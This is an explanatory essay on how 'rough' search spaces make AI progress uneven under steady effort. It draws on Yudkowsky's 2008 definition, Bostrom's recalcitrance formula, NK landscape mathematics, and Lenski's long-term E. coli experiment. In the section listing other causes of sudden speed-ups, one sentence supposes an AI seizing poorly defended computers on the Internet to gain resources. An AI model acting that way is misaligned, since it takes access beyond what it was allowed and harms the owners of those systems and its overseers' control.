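# Rough Search Spaces and the Uneven Pace of AI Progress

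## What a rough search space is, and why it matters for AI progress

A search space is rough when steady effort to find better designs yields unsteady progress. This matters for artificial intelligence because researchers improve AI systems by trying an architecture, a training method or a mixture of data, keeping what works and searching again from there. If good changes are plentiful in some parts of the space of possible AI designs and scarce in others, progress will speed up and slow down even if effort stays constant, and the growth rate in one part may be a poor guide to the rate in the next. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky named this factor "roughness" in December 2008, during an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly machine intelligence might outstrip everything around it.

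Suppose a mechanic spends forty hours a week tuning an engine for power. The search space is the set of possible engines and the changes that lead from one to another, such as advancing the ignition, enriching the fuel mixture or swapping the camshaft. Optimisation pressure is the effort put into finding better designs per unit of time, which here is forty hours a week. In evolution, this pressure comes from selection, and in an AI laboratory it comes from researchers and computing power. Slope is the improvement that a unit of effort brings at the current point in the search.

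Suppose the engine starts badly out of tune, and the mechanic, working forty hours a week, gains 8 horsepower a week for five weeks, a slope of 0.2 horsepower per hour. Once the obvious faults are fixed, the same hours bring only 1 horsepower a week for the next ten weeks. In week sixteen the mechanic fits a turbocharger, which makes all the old settings wrong but easy to correct, and the gains jump to 20 horsepower a week for five weeks. An economist would say that the returns to tuning first diminished and then rose. A linear forecast from the first five weeks would have predicted a gain of 80 horsepower over the next ten, when the actual gain was 10, and a forecast from those ten weeks would have predicted 5 over the last five, when the actual gain was 100.

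### The 2008 definition and its neighbours

Yudkowsky defined a rough search space in "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post of 1 December 2008 that became chapter 33 of the book collecting his debate with Hanson. He argued in the post that an AI would not develop at a smooth pace, and roughness comes first in his list of things that might make the pace uneven. A search space can "have unevenly distributed slope", he wrote, so that a search under constant pressure finds improvements easily for a long time and then enters a new region where they are hard to find, or the reverse.

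He used "slope" to mean the number and quality of opportunities in the region being searched. His earlier post, *Life's Story Continues*, describes the same idea in terms of how low fruit hangs and how large it is. Alongside slope, he considered resources (computing power, trials, sensory bandwidth) and efficiency, which is how well the searcher uses them. Efficiency was constant in the engine story, but slope always depends on both the space and the searcher, since a better mechanic would find more horsepower per hour on the same bench.

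Yudkowsky's wording describes uneven slope, with long easy regions and long hard ones. Steady pressure can also produce unsteady progress because the space has many local optima, which are designs that no single available change improves (ruggedness), or because most changes in some region make no measurable difference (a plateau). Roughness in the broad sense covers all three.

The other items on Yudkowsky's list are easy to confuse with a rough search space, since each can also produce a sudden change of pace. In a resource overhang, the pressure suddenly increases, as when an AI that has been improving slowly takes over poorly defended computers on the Internet or rents a bigger cloud. In a cycle, output comes back as input. Yudkowsky's example in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) is Enrico Fermi's uranium pile of 1942, where the key number was how many neutrons from one fission went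 on to cause another. The reaction dies away at 0.9994, but at 1.0006, the value Fermi reached, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. An insight is knowledge about the structure of the space, and it makes a whole range of problems easier at once, as calculus did for physics. Recursion happens when the searcher works on its own design, as when an AI finds a better algorithm for storing memories and then uses it to store its own.

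Roughness needs none of this. The same mechanic puts in the same hours with the same skill, and only the ground differs.

Cascades are harder to distinguish from roughness. A cascade is one development leading to another, as farming led to repeatable trade, trade to debt records, and debt records to writing. But when Yudkowsky discussed human evolution as a cascade in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he said that natural selection had not sped up. One easy improvement happened to lead to the next, and so, "walking at a constant rate, we fell up the stairs." Progress was uneven under steady pressure, which also fits the description of roughness. The two concepts overlap, and the turbocharger in the engine example illustrates both. The main difference is that "cascade" also explains why a stretch was easy, which is that each step opened up the next.

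Yudkowsky did not claim to see roughness everywhere. *Surprised by Brains*, his imaginary dialogue between two observers of early humans, presents a "sharp slope" in the genetic landscape as one candidate explanation for why humans advanced so far beyond chimpanzees, alongside compound interest on childhood learning and a critical threshold in the nature of thought. In the chapter that defines roughness, he described the evolution of brains up to the human level as a fairly smooth trajectory, with no speed bumps that he knew of. Brains can grow smoothly while what they can do changes abruptly. Still, it is a little odd that brain evolution, the longest search on his list of examples, illustrates the term so poorly.

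### Bostrom's formula

Six years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom compressed much of this into one line of his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on the relevant chapter, gives it as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. The higher the recalcitrance, the less intelligence each unit of effort adds, so recalcitrance is the reciprocal of slope. In the engine example, it starts at 5 hours per horsepower, climbs to 40, and drops to 2 after the turbocharger. In a rough space, recalcitrance varies along the path.

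*Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's survey, in which recalcitrance can rise or fall as work proceeds. Raising human intelligence through public health and diet runs into steeply diminishing returns. Genetic enhancement is hard at first, gets easier as the methods improve, then becomes hard again once the best gains have been made. For whole brain emulation, the copying of a human brain into software, recalcitrance would probably fall after the first success, because the work would shift from scanning tissue to editing code. Diminishing returns would set in later.

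*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017), a critique of Bostrom, shows how much the shape of that curve matters. It writes the formula as dI/dt = O/R, where I is intelligence, O is optimisation power and R is recalcitrance. If the system uses part of its own intelligence to improve itself, then O = αI + β, where β is outside help. If R is constant, I grows exponentially. If R rises linearly with I, the rate of improvement approaches a fixed value, so growth becomes linear and there is no explosion, even though the system is still improving itself. Benthall was wrong to say that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance (he discusses diet as one case), but the error does not affect the mathematical point. Both results also assume that R follows a simple pattern. If R rises and falls as the system improves, growth will not stay exponential or linear for long.

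The reading-group post marks the formula as true by definition, and Benthall complains that none of its three quantities has a unit. Unless someone measures effort separately, recalcitrance is whatever number makes the equation balance, and saying that AI research "entered a hard region" in some slow decade only repeats that the decade was slow. Roughness likewise explains the pace of progress only where someone can show that the pressure held steady, or can divide it out.

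### The argument from uneven slope to uneven AI progress

Yudkowsky never set his reasoning out as a numbered proof, but the case for taking roughness seriously in AI comes down to four premises:

1. Steady pressure on an uneven search space gives uneven progress.
2. The space of AI designs is uneven for those who search it.
3. The unevenness survives in total progress, when all the separate improvements add up.
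4. Feedback from AI to AI research enlarges it.

If all four hold, past trends in AI are a weaker guide to the future pace than they look. A smooth curve over ten years might mean that the whole space is even, or only that the search spent those ten years in one even region.

Hanson distrusted this style of reasoning in general. Two days after the definition appeared, he argued in a post also included in the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate that new abstractions are far too easy to generate, and that they should be tested on nearby cases with plenty of data before being applied to distant ones. Yudkowsky asked how anyone would have anticipated human intelligence using only abstractions that were testable before it appeared. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough information. His demand is still reasonable, and roughness can meet it better than most of the ideas in that debate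 because it can be tested on many ordinary searches.

If effort is steady and some regions of the search space are harder than others, uneven progress follows almost by definition. But it is unclear whether effort is ever steady. A laboratory that reaches a hard region can hire more people or buy more computers, and its results may then show no slowdown.

The claim about AI designs is empirical, and it depends heavily on the phrase "for those who search it". Natural selection repeatedly tries the immediate neighbours of the present design. A mind with abstractions can also learn about parts of the space it has not visited, which the believer in *Surprised by Brains* struggles to explain to a sceptic who has only seen evolution at work. The right theory may make it easy to find designs that blind trial would rarely reach, so uneven progress in one kind of search does not establish that progress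 in another will be uneven.

Overall AI progress may be steady even if individual lines of research advance unevenly. Hanson's best argument for this, from a 2010 post included in the debate book, compares minds to cities. He argued that a city works well mostly because lots of details are right, and that no grand theory of cities will suddenly make one far better than the rest. He expected minds to improve in the same piecemeal way. If AI advances through very many small gains, some lines of research will move quickly while others move slowly, and the overall pace will barely change. But this is an analogy, and it doesn't address how large the biggest details are.

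*Superintelligence 6* looks at renewable energy, where government funding changed abruptly after the 1979 oil crisis. It found surprisingly little relation between the funding and measures of technical progress, and some of the progress curves were "shockingly straight". The example was chosen before the results were seen, which makes it better evidence, but the check consisted only of looking at charts, and public money is only part of the effort behind a technology. It does suggest that total progress can be smooth when one of its main inputs is not. Perhaps progress can also be smooth when the search space is rough.

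Feedback has the opposite effect. Yudkowsky expected recursion to "amplify even small roughnesses in the trajectory", and a toy calculation shows how. If a research programme with constant effort advances 10 units a year in an easy region and 1 unit a year in a hard one, after four years it has covered 40 units in the easy region or 4 in the hard one, a ratio of ten. Now suppose the product helps with the research, so that every unit gained raises the programme's effort by 5 per cent of its starting level. In the easy region the yearly gains are 10, 15, 22.5 and 33.75, about 81 in all, while in the hard region the four-year total is about 4.3. Although the difference in difficulty between the regions hasn't changed, the ratio has nearly doubled, to 19.

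None of this requires a machine that rewrites its own code, or Yudkowsky's stronger claim that self-improvement must either stall or explode. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range of cases, from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing most of it. The size of the effect depends on how much of the research the product speeds up, which can be very little. In an example from *Superintelligence 6*, if Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their hours on web searches, a search engine that is 10 per cent faster saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast.

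The four premises don't establish whether progress will be surprisingly fast or surprisingly slow. Yudkowsky was arguing for a leap, but his "or vice versa" also allows for a slowdown. A search that has had a long easy phase may be about to enter a hard one, and feedback would make the contrast between the two phases greater. Roughness implies a leap only if the next part of the search is easy. Bostrom offered reasons why this might be true of AI near the human level: a single last insight might arrive when everything else is ready, a capable system could quickly read what humanity has already written, and its owners could simply buy more hardware. Readers in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* were not persuaded. One objected that developers would surely have used cheap hardware and the contents of the Internet on the way up, and that a last missing insight is conceivable for any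 project but seems rarely to happen on a large scale. Someone who accepts only that the search space is uneven has a reason to widen the margins of error on both sides of a trend, but not yet to change the central estimate.

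## Three kinds of roughness and how long each delays a search

How far to widen those margins depends on what makes the space rough. In a rugged space, which has many local optima, a search under steady pressure improves quickly at first, then more rarely, and then stops improving. On a plateau, progress stays flat and then jumps. Where the slope is uneven, the pace of progress changes where easy and hard regions meet. Most real spaces are probably mixtures of the three, but it still helps to consider the delays separately because each is calculated differently.

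### The NK model of ruggedness

Researchers usually study ruggedness with the NK model, a toy model from evolutionary biology named after its two settings, N and K. According to *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (2025), the biologist Stuart Kauffman and two colleagues proposed it in the late 1980s.

A design in the NK model has N parts, each in state 0 or state 1, so there are 2^N possible designs. Each part's contribution to performance depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. For each part, the model assigns a random number to every combination of those K + 1 states. Performance, which biologists call fitness, is the average of the N contributions. A search flips one part at a time and keeps the flip if performance goes up. The K other parts can be the nearest ones in a row or chosen at random, and *Local Optima Networks* (2014) reports no significant difference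 between the two in the average number of local optima.

In a design with three parts and K = 0, each part has a better state whatever the others do, so every search that keeps flipping parts until no flip helps ends at the same best design. With K = 1 and the parts arranged in a ring, each part's contribution depends on its own state and the next part's. For simplicity, suppose every part contributes 0.6 when it and the next part are both 0, 0.9 when both are 1, and 0.2 when they differ. Design 000 then scores 0.6 and design 111 scores 0.9. Any design with one 1 scores (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.33, and any design with two 1s scores (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.43.

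Design 000 is a local optimum at 0.6. One flip lowers it to 0.33 and a second raises it only to 0.43, so the search would have to change all three parts at once to improve. If a search starts at 100 and takes the largest immediate improvement, it moves to 000 and stops. If it takes the smaller improvement to 110 instead, the next flip brings it to 0.9.

At the other extreme, K is N − 1, so every part depends on every other and a single flip replaces all N contributions with new random numbers. A design's score is then independent of its neighbours' scores. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, counted the local optima in this fully random case. A design is a local optimum if it beats all N of its neighbours. Each of these N + 1 designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that a given design is a local optimum is 1/(N +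 1). There are 2^N designs, so the expected number of local optima is 2^N/(N + 1), which is about 93 for N = 10 and about 50,000 for N = 20.

A search space with enough parts can have many local optima even if the parts interact only weakly. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* cites proofs that the number of local optima grows exponentially with N, the number of parts, in several special cases, including one with K = 1, where each part's contribution to fitness depends on only one other part.

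### Why waiting times double

A search of a fully random space stops at a local optimum, but it slows down long before that. If the current design is better than a share y of all designs, a trial change improves on it with probability 1 − y, because its neighbours are in effect a random sample. An improved design is equally likely to rank anywhere between y and the top, so each improvement halves the share of better designs on average.

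De Martino and Giansanti prove in *Percolation and lack of self-averaging in a frustrated evolutionary model* that when a search starts from the worst design, on average a fraction 2^−l of the neighbouring designs are better after l successes. A success takes about two trials when half the neighbours are better, four when a quarter are, and eight when an eighth are.

Suppose a design has 1,024 parts, and so 1,024 available changes. After ten successes the expected number of better neighbours has fallen to one, so the climb ends after about ten steps. The wait doubles with each success, from 1 trial for the first to 512 for the tenth. The waits add up to 1,023 trials, and the last improvement alone takes about half of them.

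This calculation treats every step as average. A lucky step can close most of the remaining gap, which shortens a climb by more than an unlucky step lengthens it, so Kauffman and Levin's figure of log₂ N steps is an upper bound. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* (2015) gives the natural logarithm of N for a search that moves to a random better neighbour. That is about seven steps here instead of ten, though the waits between steps still lengthen geometrically.

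The doubling doesn't depend on traps either. Kauffman and Levin also considered a search that changes so many parts at once that it can land anywhere in the space. Such a search can't get stuck at a local optimum, but each improvement still halves the number left to find, so the wait for the next one doubles. After G rounds, the search has made about log₂ G improvements, which is about ten after a thousand rounds and twenty after a million.

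They tested this on simulated networks of 50 and 100 genes that switch one another on and off. In each generation they rewired half the connections in every network except the best, and kept whichever network came closest to a target pattern. The count of improvements followed the predicted curve closely. They also tried the travelling salesman problem, which here meant finding the shortest tour of 100 cities. The count again rose with the logarithm of the number of generations, but with a slope of 0.8 instead of the predicted 1.

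In most spaces similar designs perform similarly, which softens the effect. Kauffman and Levin's simplest model of this limits how far neighbours can differ in rank. Until the search is close to the top, nearly half of a design's neighbours are better, so improvements arrive at a constant rate. The halving then begins, and a chart of progress up to that point would not show it coming. However, when the search changed only one thing at a time in Kauffman and Levin's two simulated problems, improvements became rarer as performance rose.

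They expected the same pattern in technology. They argued that many improvements were easy to think of soon after someone built the first crude bicycle, but that later even minor ones became hard. This is plausible, though they offered no data on bicycles.

### How a search leaves a local optimum

A search can escape a local optimum by making larger jumps. In the fully random case with N = 10, allowing the search to flip any one or two parts at once cuts the expected number of local optima from 93 to about 18, and allowing up to three cuts it to about 6. But each design then has 55 or 175 neighbours to test instead of 10. *Stochastic individual-bases models* (2026) describes a compromise, a mathematical model in which the chance of a move depends on both how much it raises fitness and how few mutations it needs. The search can then jump over a valley of poor designs, but short jumps are more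 likely.

Larger steps are not always better. In the travelling salesman problem, a search that swapped one pair of cities per trial improved rapidly, then stalled after about 60 steps. With two or three swaps per trial it kept finding improvements, but with four it was slower than with three, and jumps to random tours were slower still. Kauffman and Levin suggest that a long jump leaves a good hill as well as its local optimum. They therefore expect long jumps to produce most of the improvement early in a search, when the current design is mediocre and many distant designs are better, and small steps to produce most of it later. Once the search has reached a local peak, it must wait for a rare long jump to land on the side of a higher hill.

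Recombination makes long jumps by combining parts that have already worked elsewhere. In the three-part example, 110 and 001 can combine into 111 in one move. But recombination does nothing for a population whose members are all 000.

A restart gives up the current design and begins again at a random one. In the same example, a search that picks at random among better neighbours ends at 111 three times in four from a random start, so two independent attempts both miss it one time in sixteen. The odds are far worse with thousands of optima, but restarting still helps because, in a fully random space, a search by single changes can reach only a tiny fraction of the local optima from any one starting point.

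Errors can also keep a search going. De Martino and Giansanti modified the search so that, when it finds a better neighbour, it sometimes moves to a random neighbour instead. If this happens one time in a hundred, their formula implies that the average share of better neighbours stops falling at about 1 per cent. A design with several hundred neighbours then usually has a better one among them, so the search may never stop. But in a fully random space, a random move lands on an average design, so the search continues partly because these moves undo its earlier gains.

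How far a local optimum falls short of the top score depends on how widely performance varies. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical stopping point is very close to the top. *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* puts it within a tenth of a per cent for designs with a thousand parts. If performance is an average over many unrelated contributions, nearly every design scores close to the mean, and even one in the top thousandth scores only slightly above it. Kauffman and Levin saw this when they used long jumps on gene networks of different sizes. After 100 generations, the mean score was 0.88 with 20 genes and 0.67 with 100 genes, compared with about 0.5 for an unselected network.

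### Plateaus and sudden endings

A change is neutral if it doesn't affect performance. A search that accepts neutral changes can move a long way across a plateau without any measured progress.

Suppose one trial in a thousand finds the way off, and the search makes a hundred trials a week. The average wait is ten weeks. If every trial has the same chance, the average remaining wait is still ten weeks after ten weeks without success. About one search in ten gets off in the first week, and one in twenty is still stuck after thirty. The pressure and the record of progress stay the same until the jump. A searcher that remembers what it has tried does somewhat better, because it never tests the same design twice.

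van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, studied standstills of this kind in simulated populations with a fixed size, a fixed mutation rate and unchanging selection. Average fitness stayed flat for long periods and then rose in short bursts. On a plateau the population was changing throughout, as its members drifted across designs of equal fitness until one of them came upon a rare exit. Sometimes the population lost its first superior member by chance, and best fitness showed a brief spike before the real jump.

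They compared plateaus with valleys, in which every route to the better design passes through worse ones. A search that accepts only improvements never crosses a valley. A population sometimes can, because a few unfit members may survive long enough to produce a descendant on the far side. The average wait is roughly proportional to

(1 / (w! × M × μ)) × (ln σ / μ)^(w−1)

where M is the size of the population, μ is the chance that a given gene mutates in one generation, w is the number of mutations needed to cross, and σ is the fitness of the current peak divided by that of the valley. Take M = 250, μ = 0.005 and σ = 2, and treat the proportionality as an equality. The wait is then about 55 generations for a valley two mutations wide, 2,600 for three and 89,000 for four. On flat ground, with the same population and mutation rate, their simulations took about 25 generations to find an exit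 two mutations away and 227 for one four away.

Width therefore matters much more than depth. At a width of two, making the peak four times as fit as the valley, instead of twice, only doubles the wait, while widening the valley by one mutation multiplies it by 46. A single mutation can easily drop an individual into a deep valley, but its descendants are unlikely to last several generations there in competition with the fitter majority.

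A large plateau can delay a population longer than a narrow valley. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield conclude that populations leave plateaus orders of magnitude faster than valleys, which is right for wide valleys, but the two waits are close when the valley has a width of two. Their rough estimate of the wait on flat ground is 2^L/(M × L × μ) generations, where L is the number of genes. This gives about 80 generations with 10 genes and nearly 29 million with 30.

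More effort shortens the wait on a plateau, but the amount depends on how the effort is used. In the simulations, doubling the population cut the wait by only about 40 per cent, because its members were related and many had the same designs. Doubling the mutation rate cut the wait by about 60 per cent, because it also spread the population out.

Changing the current design one part at a time can show whether a search is on a plateau or at a local optimum. On a plateau most of the changes do nothing, and at a local optimum they make the design worse. A chart of performance alone is not enough to distinguish the two, because in both cases performance stays flat and may then jump.

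### Uneven slope and the time it takes to climb

A search can also lose years without ever coming to a halt. Toby Ord's 2026 paper for Forethought contains a formula for this, which he uses to find out when growth can run away to infinity but which applies equally well to slow climbs. Let A be the level of performance and f(A) the rate of improvement at that level. The time to climb from level A₀ to level A′ is

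t = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A′.

At each level, a small gain dA takes time dA divided by the rate, and the integral adds up these times. The rate must stay above zero throughout, or the climb never finishes. It must also depend only on the level, not the date, which means the pressure is steady.

Suppose a search has to gain 10 units. The first 8 lie in an easy region, where it gains 4 units a year, and the last 2 lie in a hard region, where it gains 0.25 units a year. The easy region takes two years and the hard one takes eight, so the whole search takes ten. Someone who extrapolates from the first two years would expect the last 2 units to take six months, for a total of 2.5 years.

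If the hard region comes first, the search gains only half a unit in its first two years, and the same forecasting method gives 40 years for the whole climb. The total is still 10 years, because the order of the regions doesn't change the sum. At the end of year eight, the trend implies another 32 years, but the search finishes in two. Assuming that the early pace will continue makes the forecast too long in this case and too short when the easy region comes first.

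Extra pressure makes a large difference in one region and very little in the other. The figures below assume that doubling the pressure doubles the rate.

| Case | Easy region, 8 units | Hard region, 2 units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pressure, either order | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years |
| Double pressure in the hard region | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
| Double pressure in the easy region | 1 year | 8 years | 9 years |
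| Easy region takes no time at all | 0 years | 8 years | 8 years |

The hard region makes up a fifth of the distance but takes four-fifths of the time. Removing the easy region would save less time than doubling the effort in the hard one. A forecaster who knew both rates but averaged them over distance would get 3.25 units a year and wrongly predict a climb of about three years. The correct average speed is 1 unit a year, because the search spends most of its time moving slowly.

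Doubling the number of researchers may not double the rate in practice, since some will duplicate one another's work. If it raises the rate by only 40 per cent, the hard region takes 5.7 years and the total is 7.7 years. That still saves more time than any improvement in the easy region could.

The formula fails at local optima and strict plateaus, because f falls to zero there and the integral becomes infinite. A simple fix is to add the average wait at each of them to the climbing time. If all 10 units came at 4 a year but a plateau at level 8 delayed the search by eight years on average, the expected total would be 10.5 years, almost the same as before. But a search still on the plateau after four years would have gained nothing in that time, while the search on the slow slope would have gained 1 unit.

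### Measuring roughness

No single number measures all of this. *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes* (2013) describes the number of local optima as "perhaps the strongest measure" of ruggedness and search difficulty. Counting them directly requires comparing every design with all its neighbours, which soon becomes impossible as the number of parts, N, grows. For NK models with normally distributed contributions, the expected number can instead be calculated as 2^N times the probability that a random design beats all its neighbours, which depends only on how the parts interact.

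The count doesn't measure how good the optima are. In the three-part example, if matching 0s contributed 0.89 instead of 0.6, there would still be two optima, but the worse one would be almost as good as the better one. The count also doesn't measure where the optima are. *From Royal Road to Epistatic Road for Variable Length Evolution Algorithm* (2007) lists as a known property of the NK model that when K is small, the highest optima share many part-states, so finding one good design is a clue to the others. The count also depends on which changes are available, as the fall from 93 to 18 showed. Under uneven slope, it can miss the problem entirely, because a search can progress slowly for eight years even in a space with a single optimum.

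Another common measure is the autocorrelation of a random walk. Each step changes one part at random, whether or not the change helps, and the autocorrelation measures how strongly each design's score resembles the score one or more steps earlier. In the NK model, changing one part replaces, on average, K + 1 of the N contributions, so the correlation between neighbours, taken across many randomly drawn spaces, is 1 − (K + 1)/N. With ten parts, it is 0.9 at K = 0, 0.5 at K = 4, and zero at K = 9, the fully random case.

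Autocorrelation needs only a sample of designs, which is its great advantage over counting. But a random walk spends nearly all its time among mediocre designs, which a serious search soon leaves behind. If the space is smooth in the middle and random near the top, as in Kauffman and Levin's model with limited differences between neighbours, the measured correlation will mostly reflect the smooth region. Autocorrelation can also fail to distinguish plateaus from smooth slopes. In a space made of a few broad plateaus at different levels, most neighbours perform identically and the correlation is close to 1, even if a search takes years to leave each plateau.

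The length of a climb is hard to interpret because it depends on how the search chooses its steps, even when the space is equally rugged. On a fully random space with a thousand parts, *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes* gives an average of about 1.7 steps for a search that always moves to the best neighbour, about 7 for one that takes any better neighbour, and about 500 for one that always chooses the smallest improvement. The first search also ends slightly higher than the others, but it has to test all thousand neighbours before each step, so it saves more steps than trials.

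Bostrom's recalcitrance, the effort per unit gained, directly measures uneven slope at each level. Under steady pressure, it is proportional to 1/f. It covers only the levels that the search has already passed, and it depends on the unit of performance. Forethought's paper gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent. The slope can therefore be constant on one scale and rising on the other, but a local optimum remains one on both because it depends only on which of two designs is better.

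## Searches under steady pressure in bacteria, human ancestors and neural networks

Uneven progress under steady pressure is easy to produce in a toy model but harder to find in a real search, because someone has to hold the pressure steady for years and record the results. The microbiologist Richard Lenski has probably come closest to doing this. In 1988 he founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single ancestral strain, and his laboratory kept them evolving under the same conditions for decades.

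### Twelve populations of bacteria

*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* describes how a researcher transfers 1 per cent of each population to fresh medium every day. Before the next transfer, the bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations, or roughly 75 days, the laboratory freezes a sample that it can later revive.

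The bacteria reproduce without sex and don't pick up genes from one another, so each population's improvements have to come from mutation. Lenski estimated that each population had produced billions of mutations by the time the experiment passed 67,000 generations. The genome has only about 4.6 million letters, so most single-letter changes have probably occurred many times in each population.

To measure progress, researchers mix an evolved population with the ancestor in equal proportions, let the two compete for a day, and count each before and after. If the ancestor doubles five times while its descendants double six times, the descendants have a relative fitness of 6/5, or 1.2.

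During the first 2,000 generations, which took about ten months, fitness in a single population rose in steps, each as a mutation with a large effect spread through the flask. Over longer periods, average fitness across the twelve populations followed a smooth curve that gradually flattened as gains became much smaller.

A flattening curve may be approaching a ceiling, or it may just be slowing down. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski compared these possibilities in 2013, using data from 50,000 generations. In their hyperbolic model, relative fitness after t generations is

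w = 1 + at/(t + b)

which never exceeds 1 + a. In their power-law model it is

w = (1 + bt)^a

which has no upper limit. The constants a and b take different values in the two models. Both curves fit well: Lenski gives correlations with the average of 0.969 for the first and 0.981 for the second.

That is a small difference, but a forecasting test separated the models more clearly. As *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* recounts, the researchers fitted both curves to early data only, such as the first 20,000 generations, and used them to predict the rest. The hyperbolic model consistently predicted too little improvement. The power law was accurate far beyond the data used to fit it, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection?*

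Under a power law, each doubling of time eventually brings the same percentage gain. If a = 0.1, for example, the gain is about 7 per cent per doubling. If one gain of that size takes 10,000 generations, the next takes 20,000 and the one after that 40,000. The waits lengthen much as they do near the top of a fully random space, although the bacteria have not run out of improvements.

*What is adaptation by natural selection?* describes a simple model that produces this curve from two effects. First, lineages with different beneficial mutations compete, and because they can't combine their genes, some of those mutations disappear. Second, a beneficial mutation helps an already fit bacterium less than an unfit one. Passagem-Santos, Zacarias and Perfeito (2018), in *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness*, also found the second effect in a yeast, and a power-law landscape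 correctly predicted how fast several species adapted.

*The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) tested competing models against the same 50,000 generations and found that a slowing curve alone does little to distinguish them, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the bacteria live in a rugged space. Even models in which mutations don't directly affect one another's benefits can produce a slowing curve. For example, if a few mutations bring large gains and many bring small ones, selection will tend to use up the large ones first.

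The fitness curve therefore supports a mild form of the premise. Under the same daily routine, fitness improved far more per generation at the start than later, and a straight line drawn through the first 2,000 generations would have badly overestimated the gains over the next 48,000. But the slowdown was regular enough to forecast with the right curve, so uneven progress can still be predictable.

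### The wait for citrate

That curve gave no indication of the experiment's most famous event. The medium also contained citrate, a possible food that the bacteria could not use. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that after 15 years, cells in one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to consume it. A measure of citrate use alone would have shown no progress until then. The descendants of those cells came to dominate the population and then diversified.

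Minnich and Hovde (2025) write in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that no further citrate users arose in another 20 years of the experiment.

One success in twelve populations might reflect a constant small chance. Twelve populations over 15 years, plus the remaining eleven over another 20, give an estimated rate of one success per 400 population-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in the first 15 years is about 36 per cent, and the chance of no second population succeeding in the next 20 years is about 58 per cent, so neither outcome would be surprising.

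Zachary Blount and colleagues, who described the new ability in 2008, restarted the successful population from frozen samples of different ages. If the step needed only one very rare mutation, it should have been about equally likely from any starting point, but citrate users arose more readily from later samples. Earlier mutations had apparently made the step possible, or at least much more likely. Biologists call this historical contingency, which *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* defines as the dependence of adaptation on a population's history.

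Leon and colleagues connect the delay with competition inside the flask. A population had to keep its potential to evolve citrate use until competition subsided. This makes sense if the first citrate users were only slightly better off, since a lineage with a small new advantage can easily lose to one that has just made a large gain on glucose. The easy region may then have delayed the leap for as long as it offered large ordinary improvements.

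Minnich and Hovde dispute the emphasis on contingency. In an earlier experiment, their group had selected directly for citrate use and obtained it far sooner. The two results are compatible because the steady pressure on Lenski's bacteria to grow in his medium created only weak pressure to use citrate until some cells could already do so fairly well. A long wait under one kind of selection doesn't show that a trait is hard to evolve under every kind.

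The bacteria that could use citrate also didn't replace the others at once. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015), in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, report that the two types coexisted for more than 10,000 generations, or about four years. Those that couldn't use citrate lived on glucose and on other carbon compounds that the citrate users released, before going extinct.

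The bacteria show that constant conditions can produce both a smooth slowdown and a rare leap in the same system. But they are little help in estimating how often researchers should expect such leaps. The bacteria had no way to aim for the unused citrate, whereas someone who knew the recipe of the medium would have noticed it on the first day.

### Steady selection on human ancestors

Selection also improved the brains of human ancestors, but there are no frozen samples to compare, and it is doubtful whether the pressure was steady. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that it was steady enough to be informative. The mechanism of natural selection stayed essentially the same throughout mammalian evolution, with no change comparable to the origin of sexual reproduction. If further improvements had become much harder to find as brains got better, the same mechanism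 should have taken much longer to produce each one.

By Yudkowsky's reading of the fossil record, progress toward modern humans was linear or somewhat faster than linear, but not slower. It took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky admits that these names are arbitrary markers on a continuous path, so he also considers brain size, throat shape, tools and campfires.

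He also argues from the energy that brains use. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation makes brains more energy-efficient. If extra thinking brings little benefit, selection will favour a smaller brain that does the same work with less energy. Human ancestors evolved larger brains, which suggests that extra thinking was still beneficial. Economists have found a similar effect in lighting, where lower prices can lead people to spend more on light in total.

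The mathematics of selection also limits how far the benefits can have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and if it does spread, it takes about

2 ln(N)/s

generations in a population of N. With s = 0.03 and N = 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. With s = 0.001, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent and the time rises to about 26,000 generations, which is more than 600,000 years at 25 years per generation. If each improvement had been worth much less than the last, evolution would soon have nearly stopped.

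However, this calculation is about fitness, and a small gain in intelligence can bring a large gain in fitness. Yudkowsky gives the example of sexual selection, in which everyone prefers the partner who seems even slightly cleverer. Successive mutations may then keep giving their carriers a large advantage even as each one improves thinking by less.

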